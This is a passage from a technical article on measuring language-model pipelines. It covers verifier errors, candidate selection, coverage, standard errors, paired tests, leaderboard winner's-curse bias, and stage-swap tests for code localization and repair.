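| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 69% |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 59% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 37% |
| Format-only verifier | 0.213 | 28% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 | 27% |
| Single sample, no selection | 0.209 | 27% |

Flipping 10% of verdicts makes a = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With the average p of 0.209, the formula gives 70%, but the measured accuracy was only 53%. The questions differ in difficulty. On 23% of them, all 32 answers were wrong, so any answer the verifier accepted for those questions was wrong.

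The format-only verifier did no better than chance because nearly all the answers had the right format. Like ConRetroBert's applicability rate, it measures whether an output is usable, which can be almost unrelated to whether the output is correct.

Hou also used these verifiers as the reward for training the model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect verifier, while selection kept 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas selection depends on the few candidates ranked highest. Systematic errors don't cancel in training, and with the format-only verifier it kept only 16–30% of the gain.

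### Asking for more verdicts

Asking several judges helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine hardly changed final accuracy. It raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%.

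On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote of nine verdicts accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points. For a given problem, extra verdicts raise the limit in the formula only if they lower the ratio of f to a.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 verifiers, which were judges and reward models. The verifiers' success rates at picking a right answer differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gave the bad ones too much influence. Weights learned from a large set of labelled answers improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points. The researchers' method, Weaver, needs labels for only 1% of the questions and estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from its agreement with the others. The estimate assumes that verifiers' errors are independent given whether an answer is right, which is false when judges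 all accept the same wrong answers.

In Iyengar's tests, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right on 86–93% of the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was right on about 43%, while a single judge was right on 46–49%.

### Comparing selectors on one fixed pool

Two selectors tested on separately sampled pools can differ because of luck in the sampling. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, avoids this by generating five candidates for each problem and giving every selector the same five. The reference is the first candidate, which is what the system would return without any selection. A selector *fixes* a problem if it replaces a wrong first candidate with a right one, and *harms* it if it does the reverse. Its gain is

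(problems fixed − problems harmed) / all problems.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, over three runs with 2,888 problem attempts in all.

| Selector | Right answers | Fixed | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.3% | – | – |
| Smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
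| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The model from the same family and the model-written tests had similar accuracy, and the difference could be chance. But the model turned 98 right answers into wrong ones, compared with two for the tests, which matters to anyone who has to explain why a program stopped working.

The model-written tests did little harm partly because they seldom changed which candidate the system chose. At least one candidate passed them in only 36% of cases, and in the rest the system usually kept the first candidate. Their pass/fail results matched the benchmark's official results on 53% of candidates, compared with 93% for the public tests. The public tests come with the problem, and Hu checked only 50 tasks for overlap with the official tests, so the public tests' result is best read as an upper bound.

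Measuring coverage can also show that no selector is worth building. On GPQA, a perfect selector would have gained only 3.0 points, because 87.5% of the pools contained the same answer five times. The model from the same family fixed 5 of 594 cases and harmed 15. It harmed only 5% of the questions that were already right, but that lost about 2.5 points, nearly as much as a perfect selector would have gained.

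A selecting model may solve the problem itself instead of using the candidates, and a test on a fixed pool can't distinguish the two. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) controls for this by also running the selecting model on the same questions without the candidates. On TempCompass, a video question-answering test, Muse Spark 1.1 selected the right answer 87.2% of the time, eight points above a vote over the candidates. Without the candidates, it scored about one point higher than it did with them. Sampling eight answers from the weaker model therefore didn't improve accuracy over asking Muse Spark directly, which would have cost less.

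On Video-Holmes, a harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% without the candidates and 62.0% with them, while the vote scored 58.9%. The weak model Phi-3.5 gained more from the candidates, going from 32.5% to 51.8%, but still scored below the vote, so a large gain from seeing the candidates doesn't show that a selector is worth running.

### Right answers without good reasons

Coverage also counts lucky guesses. Video-Holmes questions have six options, and Qwen3.5-27B's eight samples included the right one 78.8% of the time. Eight random guesses would include it 77% of the time, since 1 − (5/6)^8 = 0.77. The model does better than random guessing, because 55.6% of its single answers were right. But the 20-point gap between its coverage and the accuracy of its vote doesn't show that it could solve another 20% of the questions.

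Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, examined the reasoning behind right answers. They sampled 16 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for each of 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers. A single sample had the right number 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 did for 68.9% of problems.

For each of 195 problems with a right answer in the pool, they chose one derivation that reached it and asked another model, GPT-5.4, whether the given facts supported each step. They didn't tell GPT-5.4 which answers were right. It judged 12 derivations supported, 181 refuted and 2 uncertain. Typical errors were invented relations and theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold.

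GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, since about 12% of the refutations involved facts that the written description didn't fully settle. People checked 20 verdicts and agreed with all of them, but only eight of those were refutations. The study also checked just one derivation per problem, so another sample might have contained a sound one. Still, 68.9% is clearly the wrong coverage figure for a user who needs a proof. For that user, the evaluation has to count a candidate as right only if its derivation is valid.

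### When more distinct candidates help

Variety in the pool mainly helps coverage. A language model's *temperature* setting controls how random its output is. For one of Chen, Tworek and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Samples drawn at a higher temperature are worse on average, but they repeat the same mistake less often. If a team tunes the temperature for pass@100 but returns a single unchecked sample, that sample is more likely to be wrong than one drawn at the best temperature for pass@1.

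A vote is more likely to pick the right answer when the wrong answers differ from one another, but less likely to when the model writes the right answer in several ways. Suppose the right answer is one half, and ten samples include "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice, "2" three times and three other answers once each. A vote on the text returns 2. If the system first merges equivalent answers, one half wins by four votes to three. In 750 attempts at hard MATH problems, Hu found that merging answers with a symbolic algebra check raised accuracy by 4.7 points over a vote on tidied-up text, correcting 39 results and making 4 right ones wrong.

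Adding samples from a different model brings less variety than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems correlated at 0.80. Mixing their samples added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if the two had failed independently. Yue and Qu replaced 4 of 16 samples from Qwen3-8B with samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Coverage rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. With only 81 problems, both changes could be due to chance.

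A count of distinct candidates means little unless the report states the pipeline stage at which they were counted. Suppose a system writes 100 programs, 60 of which have different text. Twelve of the 60 pass the example tests, and those twelve behave in only three different ways. The selector is then choosing among three behaviors, and a change that raised the number of different texts from 60 to 80 might leave it with the same three.

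*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early system for programming contests that wrote up to a million programs for a problem but could submit only a few to be judged on hidden tests. AlphaCode first discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed more than 99% of them but still left thousands. It then clustered the remaining programs by behaviour to avoid submitting several that did the same thing. Without filtering and clustering, the share of problems solved stayed flat as the number of samples grew.

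Filtering can remove all examples of a rare kind of candidate. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, studied this in training data for models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. They sorted the examples into 100 clusters of similar designs and compared ways of choosing 20% of the data. One method, which removed examples that failed automatically written tests and then chose at random from the rest, selected nothing from 12 of the clusters.

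Shen and colleagues blame the filter for this. But the random choice kept only about 43% of the examples that had passed the filter, so it would have emptied a cluster with three such examples about 19% of the time. Counting the clusters right after the filter would show how many the filter had emptied.

Their results also show that representing more clusters doesn't guarantee a better model. The last column gives the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on three benchmarks after training on each selection.

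| How the method chooses examples | Clusters represented | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| EL2N: hardest examples early in training | 72 | 44.1% |
| Cherry: difficulty of following the instruction | 78 | 43.5% |
| Tests, then random choice | 88 | 41.6% |
| VeriSelector: tests, difficulty and a quota for each cluster | 100 | 44.1% |

The method that represented the fewest clusters tied with the one that represented all 100. But VeriSelector, the paper's own method, had the best average on the other two models, which trained on 25% of the data.

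### What to report

To compare pool sizes or selectors, sample one pool per problem, save it, and report coverage, selection accuracy and final accuracy on that pool. A smaller pool should consist of the first few of the same samples. Yue and Qu did this with a weighted vote, in which each sample counts for more if a trained verifier rates it as likely to be right. Their figures give these results:

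| Samples | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.3% | 62.8% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 55.1% | 38.0% |

Someone who saw only the coverage column would double the number of samples and gain almost no accuracy. Selection accuracy depends on how often the right answer occurs, which helps explain why. With 16 samples, the weighted vote chose the right answer 4.9% of the time when that answer occurred once, 13.5% when it occurred twice and 75.6% when it occurred more often. Many of the problems that only the larger pool covered probably had just one or two right samples.

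Returning the verifier's highest-rated answer worked better when the right answer was rare (14.8% and 26.6%) but worse when it was common (67.7%). So the better selector depends on how often right answers repeat, which a team can measure in its own pool.

The evaluation should also include the accuracy of a single sample and of a plain vote, because a selector is worth the extra computation only if it beats both. It should include the number of problems fixed, the number harmed, and the number of distinct answers left after filtering and merging. If the system can decline to answer, refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers, because final accuracy is the same whether a pipeline declines 10% of problems or gets them wrong.

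## Separating a gain from chance

A gain of one or two percentage points may come from luck in training, in the sampling of answers, in the choice of test questions or in the grading. Repeating one of these steps shows only how much the score varies because of that step. For example, a model can score almost the same in every training run and still lead only because the test happened to include questions that suit it.

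### Four sources of variation

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models of a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Scores also fluctuate within a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a model this size. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more within a run also varied more between retrained models, so a team that can't retrain its model can use the last few saved versions to roughly estimate that variation.

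A trained model may also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Suppose two systems each give the same answer every time they see a given question, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Rerunning them on those questions will produce the same scores, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

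If a language model grades the answers, the score also depends on which model it is and on the wording of its instructions. Adding questions doesn't remove this error. Suppose one grader scores answers two points higher than another. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the difference is unimportant. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.45 points, and an interval around one grader's score will usually exclude the other's. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, with ordinary 95% intervals containing the right value less often as the sample grew. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing also found that the standard errors from typical evaluation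 pipelines are 40–60% too small.

| Source | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Spread over training runs | Average more runs |
| Sampling at run time | Spread over repeated answers | Average more answers per question |
| Test items | Calculation from the results on each item | Test more items, compare systems item by item |
| Grader | Spread over graders and instructions | Average several graders |

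A "±" in a results table covers only what the researchers varied. For ConRetroBert, the retrosynthesis program, Basher and colleagues report the standard deviation over three training runs on one fixed test set, so their "±" doesn't include the variation that would come from using different test items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Such intervals are sufficient only for conclusions about the tasks in the test.

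### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error of an accuracy is roughly how far it would typically move if someone drew a new set of similar questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The help desk's 71% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 62% to 80%.

Suppose a new version scores 74%. If the engineers had tested it on a different 100 questions, the standard error of the three-point difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 6.3 points. Testing both versions on the same questions usually gives a smaller error, because a question that happens to be hard lowers both scores. If the versions differ in correctness on a share q of the questions, and the gain is d, the paired standard error is

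SE = √((q − d²)/n).

If the new version corrects seven answers and gets four wrong that were previously right, q is 0.11 and the standard error is 3.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls such reductions in error "free" because they need no extra questions.

*McNemar's test* uses the same information when each answer is either right or wrong:

1. Count the questions that only the new version got right (7) and those that only the old version got right (4).
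2. Assume that neither version is better, so each of these 11 questions was equally likely to go either way.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4, in either direction.

That probability is 55%, so the gain is not evidence of an improvement. If there were 1,000 questions with the same proportions, 70 against 40, the probability would be about 0.6%.

The *paired bootstrap* also works for graded scores such as F1:

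1. For each question, subtract the old version's score from the new version's.
2. Draw n questions at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

Bala used 10,000 such draws to compare two ways of packing text for a reader model. The gain of 0.022 in F1 had an interval of 0.002 to 0.041, which barely excludes zero. Two of Bala's 14 comparisons were significant. If the two methods were equally good everywhere and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant about 15% of the time.

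### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume independent questions. Suppose the engineers ask each of their 100 questions four times, and the help desk gives the same answer every time. Treating these as 400 results would halve the standard error to 2.3 points, although the repeats added no information. Miller's *clustered* standard error corrects for this:

1. Subtract the average score from each result. For a comparison, use the differences between the two systems and subtract the average difference.
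2. Add up the results within each group, such as all answers to one question.
3. Square each group's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of results.

In the example, this again gives 4.5 points. With real models, Miller found that the correction can be large. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

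The bootstrap can account for groups of similar results by drawing whole groups instead of single results, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that models the similarity within groups directly. This method can handle more than two systems at once, but its simplest form assumes that results are equally similar in every group, an assumption Miller's formula doesn't require.

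Metrics that pool candidates need this correction too. ConRetroBert's applicability rate at 10 is computed over 50,050 templates, ten for each of 5,005 products. For EMA Mid's rate of 34.1%, the standard error is 0.21 percentage points if the templates are independent and 0.67 points if all ten for a product always succeed or fail together. The true standard error is probably between the two.

### When averaging answers helps

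Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise. If K is the number of answers per question from each system, the variance of the difference is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n.

Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical language models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This assumes an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4 points. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, two training methods differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised this to 3.5.

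Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, because this changes the system under test and can make the data noise larger. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if its chance of answering correctly would otherwise be 60%, and always get it wrong if that chance would be 40%, so two questions of similar difficulty get opposite scores.

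### The retrosynthesis reversal

In ConRetroBert's case, reaction accuracy rose by 1.16 points while template accuracy fell by 1.02. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.12 points for the frozen version's reaction accuracy and 0.09 for EMA Mid's, so the training error of the difference is

√(0.12²/3 + 0.09²/3) = 0.087 points.

The gain is about 13 times as large as its error. For template accuracy, the standard deviations were 0.44 and 0.33, which gives an error of 0.32 points. The fall in template accuracy is about 3 times as large as that error.

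The 5,005 test reactions are a much larger source of uncertainty. Basher and colleagues don't report how often only one of the two versions is correct, so estimating the paired error requires assuming a rate.

| Error considered | Standard error (points) | Reaction gain, in standard errors | Template fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.09 and 0.32 | 13 | 3.2 |
| Test items, unpaired | 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
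| Test items, paired, 10% disagreement | 0.45 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Test items, paired, 20% disagreement | 0.63 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The gain in reaction accuracy passes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors if the two versions disagree on fewer than about 17% of the reactions. Wang found that, for many language-model tests, the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of a single score. If that were true here, the versions would disagree on about 24% of the reactions, and the gain would be 1.7 standard errors. They probably disagree less than that, because they share their first training phase and rank templates without random sampling. Anyone with the saved predictions could count the disagreements in minutes. Averaging each product's results over the three runs before comparing the versions would reduce the error a little further.

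More training runs would barely reduce the uncertainty in the gain, because the error from variation between runs is already at least five times smaller than the error from the choice of test items. But the run-to-run error is a rough estimate, since with only three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The paper also gives 62.44 ± 0.09 for EMA Mid in one table and 62.49 ± 0.04 in another, and its appendix mentions two runs in one place instead of three.

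The applicability rate of first-ranked templates fell by 3.49 points. The fall is 3.6 times the unpaired test-item error, so a different set of test reactions probably wouldn't reverse it. The error from variation between training runs is unknown because the paper gives only one figure per version. If applicability varied between runs as much as template accuracy did, the difference between two single runs would have an error of 0.55 points, and the fall would still be clear. Reporting the rate for all three runs would make this assumption unnecessary.

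So the reversal very probably holds for these 5,005 reactions. The evidence that both changes would recur on a new set of patent reactions is weaker and depends on the unreported disagreements.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a team tests 20 equally accurate variants on the same 500 questions, and any two disagree on 10% of them. The difference between two variants then has a standard error of 1.4 points. Both variants contribute to that error, about 1.0 point each. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 1.9 points better than the average variant even though it is no more accurate. With 4 variants the expected lead is about 1.0 point, and with 16 it is about 1.8.

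Testing each variant for significance doesn't solve this. If 20 variants are only as good as the baseline and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. *evalci* therefore applies Holm's correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. That comparison and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

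*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on public leaderboards. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the paper estimates is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The paper's method places 13 systems in a leading group that the test can't put in order.

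They estimate the overstatement by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from the test and ranking the systems on it. Each time, they record how far the winner's score on the small set exceeds its score on the full test. They average this excess and scale it down to account for the full test's larger size. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

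Selection inflates scores more when a program repeats it many times on a few questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13–20 points above accuracy on 600 unused questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1–5 points above when it had 256. They also tested GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. Starting from a good instruction and using 16 questions, GEPA showed gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the gains on unused questions were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

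The most reliable remedy is a test set that played no part in the choice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

If no fresh data are available, a team can shrink the estimate:

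estimated score = average of all variants + h × (winner's score − average), with h = s²/(s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies, and e is the measurement error of each variant's score. To estimate s², subtract e² from the variance of the measured scores. If e is 1.0 point and s is 0.5, then h is 0.2, and a winner that scores 2.1 points above average is probably about 0.4 points better than average. In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the other rewrites was 1–51% of its measured advantage.

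Both corrections need the results of every variant, including the abandoned ones, so a paper should at least state how many variants were tried. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and variants are nearly tied, but that aggressive corrections can make the estimate too low in those cases. It also finds that a clear winner needs little correction.

ConRetroBert's EMA Mid had the highest reaction top-1 accuracy of more than a dozen versions of the second training phase, so some of its lead may be due to selection. The four versions that trained the template encoder throughout, at its own lower learning rate, averaged 62.1%, 0.8 points above the version with a frozen encoder. Since this average doesn't depend on picking the best of the four, most of EMA Mid's 1.16-point gain over the frozen version is probably not a selection effect, though all the versions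 were tested on the same reactions.

Requiring every change to pass a significance test during development can reduce the final gain. When Hu and Tang kept only rewrites that passed McNemar's test, the final gains on one task were 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller for two models than when they kept every apparent improvement. The test rejected many useful changes along with the useless ones. A team can keep unproven changes during development, as long as it measures the total gain on fresh questions at the end.

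### How many items a one-point gain needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d at the 5% level, a paired comparison with one answer per question needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

independent items. For d = 0.01, the results are:

| Comparison | Items needed to detect one point | Smallest gain that 5,005 items would usually detect |
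|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% disagreement | 3,900 | 0.9 points |
| Paired, 10% disagreement | 7,800 | 1.3 points |
| Paired, 20% disagreement | 15,700 | 1.8 points |
| Unpaired, accuracy near 62% | 37,000 | 2.7 points |

ConRetroBert's test set is therefore a little too small to reliably detect a 1.16-point gain unless the versions agree on more than 90% of the reactions. At 10% disagreement, a test on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would usually detect only gains of 4 points or more, and a test on the help desk's 100 questions only gains of about 9 points or more.

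Halving the smallest detectable gain takes four times as many items. According to Xu and colleagues, so does halving the amount by which a leaderboard overstates its winner's score. The added items also have to distinguish good systems from bad ones. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by how much scores varied between models relative to how much they fluctuated between saved versions of one model. With only the top 16 subjects, small models predicted the ranking of larger ones 2.6 percentage points more often than with the whole exam.

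### A precise proxy and an imprecise outcome

Intermediate metrics often take less work to compute than end-task accuracy, so teams compute them on far more items. Suppose a shop has 20,000 past searches with labelled documents but can grade only 500 answers. A new version of its search raises both top-10 accuracy and answer accuracy by one point, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of the items in each test.

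| Measure | Items | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 20,000 | 0.22 points | 4.5 |
| Answer accuracy | 500 | 1.41 points | 0.7 |

The true gains in search and in answers could be identical, but only the search gain is statistically significant. It shows that the search puts the labelled document in the top ten more often. The 95% interval for the answers runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.8, so they may or may not have improved. Testing more searches won't narrow this interval.

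A continuous proxy can also be more precise on the same items. Heineman and colleagues compared accuracy with bits-per-byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A model that raises this probability from 10% to 30% may still answer wrongly, so its accuracy stays the same while its bits-per-byte improves. For each metric, they divided the spread of scores across models by the fluctuation within a training run. Switching from accuracy to bits-per-byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

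Ranking small models by bits-per-byte also predicted the ranking of larger models better, raising the share of correctly ordered pairs on MBPP from 68% to 95%. But the paper ranks both sizes by the same metric, so the increase shows that bits-per-byte rankings are repeatable across model sizes. It doesn't show that the model with the better value writes more working programs.

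## Replacing a stage to measure what the end result owes to it

Suppose the shop's engineers release a new search component and a new prompt for the reader in the same week. Top-10 accuracy and the number of right answers both rise, and both gains are statistically significant. The new prompt could still account for all the extra right answers. To measure what one stage contributes, the engineers have to replace that stage's output, keep everything else the same and rerun the later stages.

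### Four replacement tests

1. Swap only the changed stage. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs, send both outputs through the same later stages, and compare the final outputs input by input.
2. Give the later stages the known right output for every input and see how far accuracy rises. This is *oracle substitution*, and the possible rise is the stage's *headroom*.
3. Give the later stages an output that has nothing to do with the input, such as the output for another input chosen at random. This is a *shuffled control*.
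4. Retune the later stages separately for the old and new versions, then repeat the swap.

A swap shows what would happen if the team released the new stage today. The help desk's new search lowered right answers from 71 to 69, so the shop shouldn't install it as things stand. It could still be the better search if the filter and the reader would work well with its results once adjusted. Bala's comparison of packing methods, which kept the reader fixed, was also a swap.

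Oracle substitution shows whether a stage is worth improving. If the reader answers 84 of 100 questions correctly when given a correct document for each, better documents could add about 13 points to its current accuracy. If it answers only 73, the engineers should work on the reader instead.

The shuffled control shows whether the later stages use what they receive. If the reader gets documents retrieved for a different question and still answers 40 questions correctly, it must be answering those from memory. At most 31 of the original 71 correct answers therefore depended on the documents. The number may be lower, because irrelevant documents can mislead the reader. A run with no documents would show how much of the drop comes from misleading documents.

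### When retuning reverses the result

A swap can make a good stage look harmful if the later stages are still tuned to the old one. The following example has two versions of a stage and two versions of everything after it:

| | Later stages unchanged | Later stages retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Old stage | 60% | 61% |
| New stage | 58% | 66% |

The left column shows the plain swap, in which the new stage lowers end-task accuracy by two points. In the right column, the engineers have tuned the later stages for each version with equal effort, and the new stage raises accuracy by five points. A team should therefore adopt the new stage only if it can retune the later ones.

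The 61% is easy to leave out because nobody plans to release the old stage with retuned later stages. Without it, the team would compare 66% with 60% and credit the new stage with six points, even though one of them comes from retuning the later stages.

The two changes also *interact*, because the new stage's effect is seven points better with retuning than without. An interaction is harder to measure than a single gain because it is a difference between two differences. If the two versions disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions in each column, each difference has a standard error of about 1.0 point, and the interaction has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. With 100 questions, the interaction's standard error would be about 4.5 points, so a seven-point interaction would not be convincing.

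### Finding the faulty file and fixing it

Many code-repair systems first *localize* a bug, which means finding the files or functions that need to change, and then write a patch. Developers usually score localization by comparing the chosen files with those the project's own fix changed.

Gangi Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SWERANK*, replaced the localizer in SWE-Fixer, a system that picks a file and then edits it, and kept the same editor. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from open-source projects. The oracle localizer picked the file that the real fix had changed.

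| Localizer | Right file ranked first | Issues fixed | Fixes as a share of right files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Fixer's own | 69.7% | 21.0% | 30% |
| LocAgent | 78.5% | 22.6% | 29% |
| SWERank | 83.2% | 24.5% | 29% |
| Oracle | 100% | 25.9% | 26% |

Better localization led to more fixes, but a perfect localizer would add only 1.4 points to SWERank's result, or about four issues. Gangi Reddy and colleagues conclude that the editing model now limits the system.

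The oracle's result fell short of the roughly 29% extrapolated from the first three rows, probably because issues whose file is hard to find are also hard to fix. Assuming the editor never succeeds with the wrong file, it fixed 29–30% of the issues for which each real localizer found the right file. The oracle supplied the right file for another 16.8% of issues, and the editor fixed only about 8% of those.

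Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that localization and repair improved together much more closely in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*. Their localizer can search a project's past changes and read summaries of its most frequently edited files. They passed the results of six localizers to the same repair program on SWE-bench Verified. From the worst localizer to the best, the share of issues with every relevant file in the first five results rose from 54.3% to 76.5%, and the share resolved rose from 26.8% to 40.4%. All six localizers ranked in the same order on both measures.

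This repair program writes ten patches for each issue and uses tests to choose one, so it may be better than SWE-Fixer's editor at fixing an issue once it has the right location. The two studies also used different benchmarks and different measures of localization, which makes their slopes hard to compare. Wang and colleagues didn't replace localization with an oracle, so their results don't show how much more the program could gain from better localization.

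Comparisons between whole systems can suggest a much weaker link between localization and issues resolved. *CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems' results on SWE-bench Lite. Infant-Coder changed the right function most often, in 52.0% of issues, but resolved only 30.0%. OpenCSG Starship changed the right function in 50.3% and resolved 39.7%. These systems differ in every stage, and the function match rate is computed from the finished patch, so it partly measures the repair stage too. The comparison shows that the match rate is a poor way to rank systems, but it doesn't show how much localization contributes to either system's result.

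A second comparison in the paper comes closer to swapping only the localizer. CoSIL's localizer ranked a correct function first for 48.0% of issues, against 25.0% for Agentless 1.5, and both systems wrote patches the same way. Yet CoSIL resolved 94 of the 300 issues and Agentless resolved 96. However, the Agentless figures came from its published outputs, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the language model they accessed through an API behaved differently when they ran CoSIL. Rerunning the repair stage for both localizers at the same time would have removed that doubt.

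They did this in another experiment, which passed the results of three localizers to two repair models. These are the figures for SWE-bench Verified:

| Localizer | Right function in first three | Fixed by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fixed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 46.0% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| OrcaLoca | 46.8% | 23.8% | 27.8% |
| CoSIL | 60.6% | 26.4% | 29.8% |

CoSIL's lead of about 14 points in localization shrank to 1 to 3 points in repair. Agentless and OrcaLoca swap ranks when the repair model changes, but they differ by only three or four issues out of 500 each time. On this benchmark, CoSIL led Agentless by 3.2 points with Qwen and 1.2 with GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Lite, it led by 1.7 points with Qwen and 3.3 with GPT-4o. These results don't consistently show that either model makes better use of good locations.

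### When the later stage can do the job itself

Most repair agents search the code on their own, so an added localizer helps only if it improves on what the agent would have found anyway. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models in each of two agent frameworks, SWE-Agent and OpenHands. Its localizer, also called SHERLOC, gives the agent a location and a written diagnosis that includes the cause of the bug and an idea for fixing it.

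Every model ran on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under several conditions. In the *baseline*, the agent gets no outside help. *Masked* also removes file paths and project names from the issue text. *Shuffled* gives the agent SHERLOC's finding for a different, randomly chosen issue. *Oracle* gives it a finding that GPT-5.2 wrote after seeing the real fix. The first five rows show the share of issues resolved with SWE-Agent.

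| Repair model | Baseline | Masked | Shuffled | SHERLOC | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 45.4% | 40.2% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 41.2% | 43.2% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 41.6% | 33.8% | 49.4% | 71.0% |
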